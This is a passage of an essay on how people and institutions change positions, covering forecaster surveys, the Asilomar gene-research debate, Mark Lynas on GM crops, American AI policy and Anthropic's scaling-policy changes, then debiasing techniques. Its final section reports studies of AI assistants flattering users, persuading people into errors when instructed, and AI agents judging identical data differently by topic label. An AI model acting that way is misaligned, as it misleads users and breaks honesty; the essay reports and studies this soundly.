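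A different group of forecasters has since revised its forecasts in the direction of the evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a panel that answered questions about AI's impact in mid-2025, then answered one of them again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The repeated question was how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

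Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both surveys, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups roughly halved in nine months without an organised debate. Superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" as the most likely level in the first survey and "technology of the century" in the second.

Of these participants, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% rose by more than that and 11% fell by more. One point on this scale is the distance from credit cards to electricity, so someone could revise her view of AI considerably and still count among the 74%. Some of the larger changes, in both directions, may not reflect learning, because people who answer a difficult question twice, nine months apart, will often give different answers even if they have learned nothing in between.

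That question didn't cover catastrophe, so the results can't show whether the sceptics of 2023 have changed their minds. They also can't show that panelists moved far enough. In the same survey, participants forecast the longest software task that an AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, with length measured by the time a human expert takes. The medians for experts and superforecasters were about three and a half hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a model that had reached three hours and six minutes, up from an hour and a half at the start of the survey period. This suggests that even forecasters who had raised their expectations of AI still expected it to improve too slowly.

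## Three technology debates in which people changed position

A forecaster who lowers a probability from 25% to 20% leaves a record that anyone can check. People in public debates seldom give numbers, so outsiders have to judge a change of position from what they said, when they said it and what they could have known then. In each debate below, it helps to ask what people had said publicly, what evidence was new when they changed position, whether their interests had changed too, how they explained the change and how others reacted.

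### Gene research after 1974

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after other scientists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people.

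In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published "Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules", a letter in *Science*. They asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. They admitted that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". The signatories included James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, and Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, whose work had made the new technique practical.

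About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should follow the moratorium. They agreed that most experiments should go ahead, with precautions that matched the estimated danger, and that a few should wait. The precautions included physical ones, such as sealed cabinets, and biological ones, such as using bacteria too weak to live outside a laboratory. In their summary statement, the organisers called this a first assessment. They said that standards of protection should be "greater at the beginning" and change as methods and estimates of the risk improved. They added that many of the hazards might prove less serious or less likely than suspected, and asked for research to find out.

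The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976 that set four levels of physical precautions and three of biological ones, and banned some experiments.

Over the next few years, the danger came to seem much smaller. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists reviewed evidence that K-12, the strain of E. coli that most laboratories used, survives poorly in the human gut. The chairman reported that they believed adding foreign DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic germ. In 1979, NIH scientists published tests in which they gave mice bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH loosened its rules in January 1979, again in 1980 and several times afterwards, until most routine experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions.

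Nobody had to recant for the rules to be loosened. The Asilomar statement had said that the rules should change as estimates of the risk changed, so a scientist who supported strict rules in 1975 and looser ones in 1979 was keeping to the same position. The NIH could also move one kind of experiment down a containment level without deciding whether the original fear had been foolish, and it could amend its guidelines without asking Congress. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on gene research in 1977 and 1978, and if one had passed, each change might have needed another vote.

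Some of the signatories came to regret the alarm. By 1977, Watson was attacking the rules and saying he should not have signed the letter. Cohen complained in *Science* that people had treated the scientists' caution as evidence of danger. Berg, however, still defended Asilomar in *Nature* in 2008 and thought that discussing the risks openly had won the public's trust.

The timing of Watson's change makes it hard to credit to the evidence. He was already arguing against restrictions at Asilomar, seven months after signing the letter and two years before the Falmouth meeting. He may have thought the problem through more carefully, or he may have seen how much the restrictions would hamper tumour virus research at the laboratory he directed. He turned out to be right that the danger was small, but that does not explain why he changed his mind.

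Other scientists' interests had changed along with the evidence. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976. Researchers also feared that politicians would take over regulation. In July 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted to halt some of the work at Harvard and MIT for three months. The historian Susan Wright has argued that the Falmouth meeting dealt mainly with whether K-12 could cause an epidemic, a separate question from whether laboratory workers could be infected. She has also argued that scientists who wanted looser rules presented the meeting as a much broader reassurance than it was.

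Wright's argument is compatible with the later safety record. Decades of experiments without a known public health disaster suggest that the NIH was right to relax the rules, but nobody had that record in 1979. The record also doesn't show that the 1974 letter was a mistake, because the signatories knew very little at the time, said so, and asked for a short delay.

### Mark Lynas and genetically modified crops

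Mark Lynas, a British environmental writer, took a firm position against genetically modified (GM) crops, which are plants whose DNA scientists have altered directly, often by adding a gene from another species. In the late 1990s, he took part in raids to destroy trial plots of GM crops, called the technology dangerous, and helped build the British campaign against it. On 3 January 2013, he opened a speech to the Oxford Farming Conference by apologising for all of this.

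Lynas went through his old beliefs. He had assumed that GM crops would increase the use of chemicals, but found that pest-resistant cotton and maize needed less insecticide. He had thought that only big companies benefited, but found that farmers had gained billions of dollars. He had believed that nobody wanted the crops, but farmers in India and Brazil had been so keen that they planted pirated seed. He had also thought that mixing genes between species was unnatural, then learned that viruses also move genes. He said that people had eaten three trillion GM meals without one substantiated case of harm, and that the debate about safety was over.

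Little of this evidence was new in 2013. Lynas said he was still attacking GM crops in the *Guardian* in 2008, although he had done no academic research on them and did not think he had read a peer-reviewed paper about them. In his account, the change began when he wrote books on climate change and told sceptics to respect the scientific consensus. A reader then pointed out that opposing GM crops because big corporations sold them was like opposing the wheel because car companies did. He started reading and found that he was rejecting a consensus on GM safety much like the one he defended on climate.

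His earlier statements partly support this account. He had argued for GM crops in a television documentary in 2010 and in his book *The God Species* in 2011, so he had already changed his position publicly before the speech. But his claim that he had "discovered science" is also flattering, because it implies that people who still opposed GM crops had not discovered it.

Lynas's interests had changed as well. He had won the Royal Society's science book prize in 2008, and a respected science writer has more to lose from ignoring a scientific consensus than a campaigner does. Wanting to be consistent, or to keep the respect of scientists, could have led him to read the research and also affected how he read it. But he said he lost friends over the change. In 2011, the *Guardian* reported on a leaked document in which EuropaBio, a biotechnology lobby group, named him as a possible "ambassador"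 for GM crops. He said he would not accept such a role. After his reversal, he worked with the Cornell Alliance for Science, which promotes agricultural biotechnology, but that work cannot have caused the reversal unless he had foreseen it.

Some of Lynas's former allies disputed how large a part he had played in starting their movement, which mattered because much of the speech's force came from who gave it. Others answered his arguments. Doug Gurian-Sherman, a plant scientist at the American campaign group Union of Concerned Scientists, said Lynas had ignored evidence that did not suit him. Gurian-Sherman argued that GM traits had added little to crop yields compared with ordinary breeding, and that crops engineered to survive weedkiller had led farmers to spray more of it and had produced resistant weeds.

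Both sides could cite accurate figures on chemicals. A 2012 study by the agricultural economist Charles Benbrook estimated that GM crops had cut American insecticide use by 123 million pounds between 1996 and 2011, but had raised herbicide use by 527 million pounds. Lynas had mentioned only the drop in insecticide use. But Benbrook's total does not show that the crops made farming more dangerous, because some chemicals are much more toxic per pound than others.

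In 2016, the US National Academies of Sciences reviewed the research and found no substantiated evidence that foods from GM crops were less safe to eat than other foods. It also found no sign in national figures that GM crops had made American yields of maize, soya or cotton grow faster. A critic who had opposed GM crops because she thought the food was poisonous had good reason to change her position, but one who objected to weedkiller or the power of seed companies had much less. After the speech, people often called both kinds of critic anti-science, which hides the difference between their objections.

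### American AI policy in 2025 and 2026

A government's change of position is harder to interpret than an individual's, because it can happen when different people gain influence within the government. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI, which the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). According to *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the order required developers of the largest models to notify the government before training them and to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful.

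President Donald Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Three days later he signed another, which revoked policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation", according to the text reproduced by the legal website Counsel Stack. The following month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, spoke of a "doomer industrial complex" that used fear to capture regulators. The quotations from Vance and Sacks come from Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at the AI company Anthropic.

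The administration made at least two claims: that fears about AI were exaggerated, and that rules would hurt American companies, particularly small ones. The evidence from spring 2026 bore mainly on the first. Anthropic's new model, Mythos, was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to a few organisations. *The End of the AI Binary* (Frazier, 2026) reports tests by Britain's AI Security Institute which found that an attacker with little skill could use Mythos, or a new OpenAI model, for extensive cyberattacks. American defences were already known to be weak, as an inspector general had found in 2025 that the US Navy had made minimal progress in fixing its security flaws.

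By early May, officials were discussing a formal government review of new models before release, according to Platformer. The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120. Kevin Hassett, who led the National Economic Council, said AI models might need a process like the one for approving new medicines.

The policy that followed was weaker than these remarks suggested. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked companies for 90 days of access before a model's release, and that the White House dropped it after the industry complained of overregulation. Trump, quoted in Newsday, said he cancelled the signing because he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Both explanations could be true, since the companies could have complained by warning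 him about China.

The order he signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created a voluntary arrangement. Companies could let the government examine a model with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under one clause, nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing. Crowell & Moring nonetheless considers the order broader than Biden's in one respect, because Biden had asked for test results and not for the models themselves.

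The order does not acknowledge a change of mind. It begins by refusing to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and then says that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". This presents the new policy as a response to new facts, which is at least partly true, but leaves out that officials had mocked the people who predicted those facts. A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safety, told NOTUS that the change in tone was "an immense shift". Techdirt's *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026) criticizes the earlier plan, describing officials who tear down structures, discover that they needed them and then rebuild them badly.

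Mythos is the obvious explanation for the shift, but other things had also changed. Sacks had recently left his post as AI adviser for a seat on a White House advisory council. Platformer adds that a public backlash against data centres was putting the administration at odds with its own voters. The government was also in a legal fight with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose. Some officials were trying to remove Anthropic's models from government while others were trying to get Mythos into more agencies. The administration's position may therefore have changed because some officials gained influence and others lost it, without any of them changing their views.

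In September, Trump returned to something like his earlier language. In a post quoted by Shalev (2026) in *Trump rejects the AI rules the AIs themselves asked for*, he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX". This was not quite a second reversal, because the June order was about hacking, and a person can accept that AI is good at hacking and still think it will never take over the world. The evidence from Mythos was also much stronger on hacking than on takeover.

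### Companies that came to want formal rules

The June order was voluntary, but the government soon went beyond it. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), summarising Politico reporting, says that the White House imposed export controls that stopped Anthropic from releasing new models, and pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. By late June the White House had partly lifted the controls on Anthropic's most advanced model but was still blocking another, Fable 5, without saying why.

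Many technology investors and executives had given money to elect Trump, hoping he would leave AI alone. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), which also draws on Politico, reports that executives at leading AI companies now thought the improvised controls were more damaging than anything Biden had proposed, and wanted a formal framework. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group that represents some of those companies, asked for a "formal process" to replace one-off decisions about releases.

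This change of position, which commentators found ironic, could have happened without anyone revising a belief about AI. Suppose an executive prefers no rules to predictable rules, and predictable rules to unpredictable controls. In 2024 the choice seemed to be between no rules and Biden's rules, so she backed deregulation. In June 2026 it seemed to be between a formal process and White House decisions that could change from week to week, so she asked for the formal process. Her preferences stayed the same, and she could have thought AI harmless throughout.

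It is also unclear how many individuals switched. The executives in Politico's reporting were anonymous, and the people in the industry who complained about a 90-day review in May may not be the ones who requested formal rules in June. Showing that someone changed position requires both statements from that person, but most of the evidence here only shows that both came from the same sector.

The new evidence may have influenced these executives mainly indirectly. Mythos alarmed the government, and the government's response changed what was in the companies' interests. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" and blamed officials who had dismissed the risks and so had not hired experts or prepared. Khan had a stake in this criticism because he had worked for the administration whose approach Trump had scrapped, but later events give it some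 support. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had finished the voluntary testing framework in August and still not published it.

Frazier, a legal scholar who welcomed the turn towards oversight, wanted Congress to write the rules because he thought the president had no legal power to impose reviews. He also wanted any such law to include an expiry date and compulsory reviews. The NIH's guidelines had shown that being able to revise rules is useful, though the NIH had published them rather than Congress.

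### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic had changed one of its own public commitments a few months earlier. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, listed levels of ability that its models might reach, such as the ability to help make biological weapons, and the safeguards each level would need. The company presented the policy as a public promise not to train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, and to pause if those safeguards were not ready.

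Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that commitment. Williams and Freund compare the versions in detail in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, a research organisation. The table gives the main differences.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready for the next level | Pause development and release | No commitment to pause |
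| Protection against theft by hostile states | A requirement Anthropic set for itself | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Existing safeguards on chemical and biological weapons | In force | Still in force, whatever competitors do |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Also an overall risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals, which are not binding |

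The old commitment was weaker than it sounded. Williams and Freund found a clause in the first version that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival seemed about to cause a catastrophe. The second version widened this to cover any competitor about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Many people still thought the pledge was binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily get that impression, although the company could always revise the policy.

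Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The thresholds had proved hard to apply, because tests often could not show whether a model had passed one. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some safeguards for the highest levels, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

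The company says it already recognised when it wrote the first policy that it would probably find the later safeguards difficult or impossible to achieve alone. It had hoped that governments and other companies would have joined in by the time it needed the safeguards. Between 2023 and 2026, it learned that they had not, and that the tests were less decisive than it had expected.

In the Asilomar case, the NIH loosened its rules because the danger looked smaller. Anthropic, by contrast, loosened its commitment when it could no longer argue strongly from its own tests that the biological risk from its models was low, though the tests did not show that the risk was high either. New evidence about the danger therefore cannot justify the change. The company argues instead that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research.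 That could be true even if the danger were growing, but a company that simply didn't want to stop selling its products would make the same argument.

Williams and Freund make several objections. Breaking a promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments. A report in which the company admits that the risk is too high but explains why it will go ahead anyway is unlikely to have the same effect. Other companies had modelled their policies on Anthropic's and might now weaken them without adding any new reporting. Anthropic would also mostly be evaluating itself, since its risk reports get outside review only in narrow circumstances.

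They reacted negatively at first but viewed the policy more favourably after studying it. They reasoned that Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, or kept it on paper and used the escape clause, which would have tempted the company to play down the risk. Dropping the promise openly seemed better to them than either option. They thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever have paused, so they believed less had been lost than others thought. This argument is persuasive if they are right about what the company would have done, but it offers little comfort to someone who had trusted the promise, because it implies that the trust was misplaced.

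The policy's wording has kept changing, and Anthropic lists three more versions through the end of May 2026. Frequent revision is reasonable for rules about a technology that changes this fast, but it makes any single version less useful as a commitment.

### When companies ask for regulation

Williams and Freund also objected that a company which blames competition for its choices ought to push harder for laws that bind everyone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since done so. On 12 September 2026, he published an essay calling for oversight, and within hours the other leading laboratories backed a slower pace of development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). At the White House on 29 September, six companies signed a one-page accord that left them largely to police themselves and that Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's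 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start", while Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

Amodei went further on 30 November. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he proposed independent audits, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one, and government power to block training or release. Sacks called this "regulatory capture", because only big companies can absorb the cost of such rules. As of early December, Congress had passed no new law.

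Sacks had said much the same in 2025. Mythos gave him a reason to stop dismissing fears about AI's abilities as fearmongering, but it had no bearing on whether a start-up can afford an audit, so he could reasonably keep that objection. Assuming that he kept it out of stubbornness would be as wrong as assuming that Amodei wants regulation to protect his market share.

A company's request for regulation is weak evidence of its motive. Suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to fear its own technology or to want to burden its rivals. If a fearful company would ask for rules 80% of the time and one that wants to burden its rivals would ask 60% of the time, the request should raise her confidence that the company is fearful from 50% to only about 57%. An act that hurts the company itself is stronger evidence. If a fearful company would delay its next model 40% of the time and the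 other kind 10%, a delay should raise her confidence from 50% to 80%.

VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. But the information came from Amodei's essay, and an outsider can't easily tell whether the delay also had commercial or technical causes. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. A company with such prospects could be sincerely frightened and also stand to gain from rules that its smaller competitors cannot meet.

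Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, observes that few people trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it. Distrust is a fair reason to discount what Amodei says about his motives, but it is not an argument against audits. People can investigate whether audits would catch a dangerous model, and what they would cost a small company, without deciding whether he is sincere. They can also compare his proposals with Anthropic's conduct, for example by checking whether the company still supports a rule once a draft would cost it more than it would cost its rivals.

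## Habits that help a person weigh evidence fairly

Resolving to be fair seems to do little on its own to reduce bias. When Taber and Lodge asked their students to be even-handed, the most knowledgeable still took most of their arguments from their own side. PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* describes two experiments in which people rated political arguments. An argument's fit with the rater's beliefs affected the ratings about three times as much as its quality did, and whether people stated their beliefs before or after rating made no apparent difference. Most of the habits researchers have tested rely instead on a specific step, which a person can take alone or with a colleague.

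### Considering the opposite

The simplest step for an adviser reading a study is to ask whether she would have judged its method the same way if it had found the opposite.

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared the strategy in its title with a plain instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible. One experiment used evidence about capital punishment, and the other looked at how people test a first impression of someone's personality. In both, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the plain instruction did. Participants' wish to please the researchers doesn't easily explain this, because the plain instruction made it more obvious what the researchers wanted.

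Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) asked German car dealers and mechanics to value a used car after hearing a suggested price, which was high for some and low for others. The two groups' estimates differed by roughly 1,000 marks. Among experts who first gave reasons why the suggested price might be wrong, the gap was only about 350 marks.

Trying to list many reasons can do harm. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker asked people how a past event might have turned out differently. People who had to think of ten ways found it so hard that they became more convinced the actual outcome had been inevitable. Two or three serious reasons are probably enough.

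A flaw in a study can matter more for one result than for the opposite result. If a drone trial ran only in good weather, a low injury count is weak evidence that drones are safe, but a high count would be even more worrying than it looks. An adviser would be right to object to the weather only when the count is low, as long as she can explain the difference.

### Deciding in advance what would change one's view

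Before opening a report, an adviser can list the results it might contain and write down how confident she would be in her position after seeing each one. She can also note which results, if any, would change her position.

Writing down in advance what would count against a forecast is meant to make it harder to explain the result away afterwards. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) discuss the excuses people make when a forecast fails, such as saying that the predicted event nearly happened. A forecaster can still say that, but it sounds less convincing if she wrote beforehand that a near miss would not count.

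This habit has less direct evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. Lilley and Wheaton found that people were more responsive to a fact if they had first said how they would respond to it hypothetically, but mostly on the exact question they had answered. Wheaton told UCLA Anderson Review that answering first "ties their hands". The adviser should therefore write about both the number of injuries and the decision she will face, such as whether to keep the permits.

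A person who plans in advance what evidence would change her mind may set conditions that no evidence could meet. Bayes' rule offers a check, because her possible later credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, must average out to her current credence. If some results would raise her credence and none would lower it, she has made a mistake. A report may also have a fault that she did not anticipate. She then needs to depart from her plan, but should record that she did so after seeing the result.

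### Putting numbers on beliefs and scoring them

The adviser has to write down probabilities for events in the near future and check them later to find out whether she is usually right when she says 70%. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. If she gives an event a 90% chance and it happens, her score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)², or 0.02. If it doesn't happen, her score is 1.62. Zero is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and saying 50% every time scores 0.5 on yes-or-no questions.

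Forecasters can expect the best score when they state the probability they believe. Someone who believes 70% and says so can expect to average 0.42, where lower is better. If she says 90% to sound decisive, she can expect 0.50, the same as if she had said 50%.

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, tested whether training improves forecasts. Over two years, volunteers forecast 199 world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to a 45-minute online course that taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence and other common errors. The researchers also assigned some volunteers to work alone and others to share information in teams. The table gives average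 Brier scores from the first year, grouped by when people made their forecasts.

| | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| In a team, no training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| In a team, probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Among people working alone, training improved forecasting scores by roughly a tenth at first and a little less by the end. Over four years of such tournaments, the yearly improvement ranged from 6 to 12%. That is modest, but the training took only 45 minutes, and few other habits have such strong evidence behind them. In the later weeks, working in a team helped more than training did, although team members had also learned how to criticise each other's forecasts constructively.

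The forecasters were least reliable when they claimed certainty. When they gave a forecast of 100% soon after a question opened, they were right only about 70% of the time. The adviser should therefore be wary of certainty about a technology in its first year.

A person's score on a single forecast is weak evidence of their judgement. In 2011, the best forecasters thought a deadly clash in the South or East China Sea was unlikely before the end of the year, and they lowered their estimates as the months passed. Then a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. On that question, trained teams did worse than untrained people working alone.

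It is also unclear how far these results apply to technology policy. The average question stayed open for 102 days, while the adviser may wait ten years to learn how many people drones injure. She can score herself on shorter-term questions, such as whether the ministry will record more than five injuries by June, but she cannot use a score to decide how many injuries are too many. Most forecasters also did not start with a public position to defend.

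Forecasting may make people less partisan. According to a summary by Good Judgment, a forecasting company, people who made forecasts about American politics in a two-year tournament held more moderate policy views than people who did not, and also thought their opponents were more moderate. Forecasting may have caused these differences, but moderate people may also be more likely to keep forecasting for two years.

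### Judging the method before the result

Scientists can use blind analysis, a stricter way to stop a result from affecting how they judge the evidence. A computer hides the true results, for example by adding random noise or scrambling the labels, until the researchers have settled how to analyse the data. Robert MacCoun, a psychologist and law professor, told Stanford News (2015) that some particle physicists and cosmologists already considered the method essential. He and the physicist Saul Perlmutter had just called for its wider use in an essay in *Nature*. Researchers may do further analysis after lifting the blind, but they have to label it as done afterwards, and readers should trust it less.

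An adviser can judge a study's method before knowing its results. A colleague removes the results and conclusions from the report and passes on the rest. The adviser rates the method, lists its faults and says how much a result from such a study ought to count, and then reads the findings. *Blinded interpretation of study results can feasibly and effectively diminish interpretation bias* describes a version for medical trials, in which researchers write their interpretation before anyone reveals which group received the treatment.

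People's expectations can affect even their measurements. Asian Scientist's *Scientists, Don't Turn A Blind Eye To Bias* reports a large review of biology papers in which scientists who knew which samples they were recording found effects 27% stronger, on average, than those who worked blind. Scientists who work blind may also be more careful in other ways, so that figure may overstate the effect of blinding.

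Sarafoglou and colleagues tested blind analysis in *Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project* (2023). They gave 120 research teams the same questions and data. 61 teams published a plan in advance, and 59 used blind analysis, planning their work on an altered version of the data. The blinded teams departed from their plans less often, probably because they could see what the data looked like before committing to a plan. Both methods took about the same time.

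Readers have shown the same need for blinding. *Of preferences and priors* (Celniker and Ditto, 2024) reports four studies with 4,010 people in total. It compares the ratings of people who knew a study's result with a benchmark set by people who had not yet learned it. A person who has not seen a result can't mark the study down for it, so blinding protects her first rating, but she is much less certain to keep that rating after learning of an unwelcome result.

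Hiding results doesn't help everyone. In *Can Results-Blind Selection Improve Science Communication?*, 413 journalists, editors, teachers and students of journalism read summaries of real psychology studies, some with the results removed. Whether or not they could see the results, they were more interested in the studies that had replicated.

The method also depends on having a willing colleague, and the adviser will often have seen the headline already. Some faults show only in the results. If a report claims that 200,000 flights caused no injuries, even minor ones, the adviser has reason to ask how anyone counted injuries. MacCoun wanted researchers to test blind analysis like any other treatment and did not think it should be compulsory.

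### Looking for cruxes with an opponent

An opponent has a reason to look for faults that an adviser would miss. To make use of this, each of them lists the facts that would change their own view, and they look for one on both lists. They then agree on how to check it and how much each possible answer would change their confidence in their views. The Center for Applied Rationality, an American group that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a version of this method called "double crux".

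Suppose a colleague signed the rival letter against licensing. He and the adviser might argue about freedom and safety for an hour before finding that both would reconsider if they knew how often drones fall onto streets. If so, they can stop arguing and ask for the maintenance logs. If she would still want permits for the sake of consent, they have at least learned that the logs won't settle their disagreement.

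No good trial seems to have tested whether two people who look for cruxes reason better than two who simply argue. The closest evidence comes from adversarial collaborations, which demand far more work. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) carried one out in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* because they disagreed about whether conservatives or people at both political extremes hold their beliefs more rigidly. They listed 44 measures of rigidity that researchers had used and discarded any that one of them thought unfair, which left only how far people revise a belief when they see evidence.

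The team then tested 6,181 Americans. Conservatives were slightly more rigid than liberals, and people with extreme views were generally slightly more rigid than moderates, but the effects were so small that the team advised against broad claims about either. Because the team had agreed on a measure first, it was hard for anyone to blame the test for the results. But the results apply only to that measure, and the 43 discarded measures could have produced different ones.

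Resolving a crux may also do little to settle a disagreement. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the answer to one of the best cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of participants.

### Affirming something else first

Self-affirmation is meant to make unwelcome evidence less threatening. Before reading the evidence, a person spends a few minutes writing about a value that matters to her but is unrelated to the issue, such as friendship or a sense of humour. In theory, someone who feels secure about herself has less need to defend her opinions.

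Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000), in *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence*, found that people who had done a self-affirmation exercise were more open to evidence against their views on capital punishment. *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior* (Lyons and colleagues, 2022) later brought together political studies by separate teams, which had used different exercises, and reported little effect on policy attitudes, factual beliefs, conspiracy beliefs or hostility to the other party.

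The evidence is somewhat better in health, where a 2015 meta-analysis by Epton and colleagues found that people who had done a self-affirmation exercise were a little more accepting of warnings about their own behaviour, by about a sixth of a standard deviation. The exercise takes only ten minutes and is unlikely to do harm, but the adviser would probably do better to spend that time considering the opposite.

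### AI assistants as critics

An AI assistant can produce the opposing case in seconds, at any hour, and the adviser doesn't have to worry about looking foolish in front of it. *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues With AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) showed that such conversations can change firm beliefs. The researchers asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then replied to those reasons over three rounds. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, compared with almost no change among people who discussed something unrelated. The effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found one misleading and none false.

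In a follow-up, the effect disappeared when the researchers told the model to persuade people without using facts. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the dialogues also worked when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. The facts therefore seem to account for most of the effect.

But an assistant can also argue people into errors. Costello and other colleagues reported in 2026 that GPT-4o could raise belief in a conspiracy theory about as much as it could lower it, depending on its instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. So if a conversation changes the adviser's mind, she can't take that as evidence that she is closer to the truth, and she has to check the claims that persuaded her.

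AI assistants also flatter their users. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that five assistants praised a piece of writing more when the user claimed to like it. In three experiments with 3,285 people, Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's political views more extreme and more certain, while conversations with one that disagreed had the opposite effect. People enjoyed the agreeable chatbot more and thought it unbiased, but they thought the one that disagreed was very biased. Companies have since replaced the models in these studies, and newer ones may flatter less, but companies still have a reason to make chatbots agreeable because users prefer agreement.

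Even an assistant that ignores its user's opinions can judge evidence unevenly. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) had four AI agents analyse invented data in 1,800 runs covering medicine, elections and war. In the medical task, each agent received 20,000 patient records and had to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The exposure was harmful and the numbers were the same every time, but its name changed from alcohol to "exposure X" to COVID-19 vaccination. Before seeing the data, all four agents had rated alcohol the most likely cause and vaccination the least.

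One agent, GLM-5.2, found harm in every run about alcohol but in only 12% of runs about vaccination. An easy mistake was to adjust for medical visits and medication recorded after the exposure, which hides part of the harm. Claude Opus 4.8 based its final answer on that adjustment in 6% of runs about alcohol and 66% of runs about vaccination.

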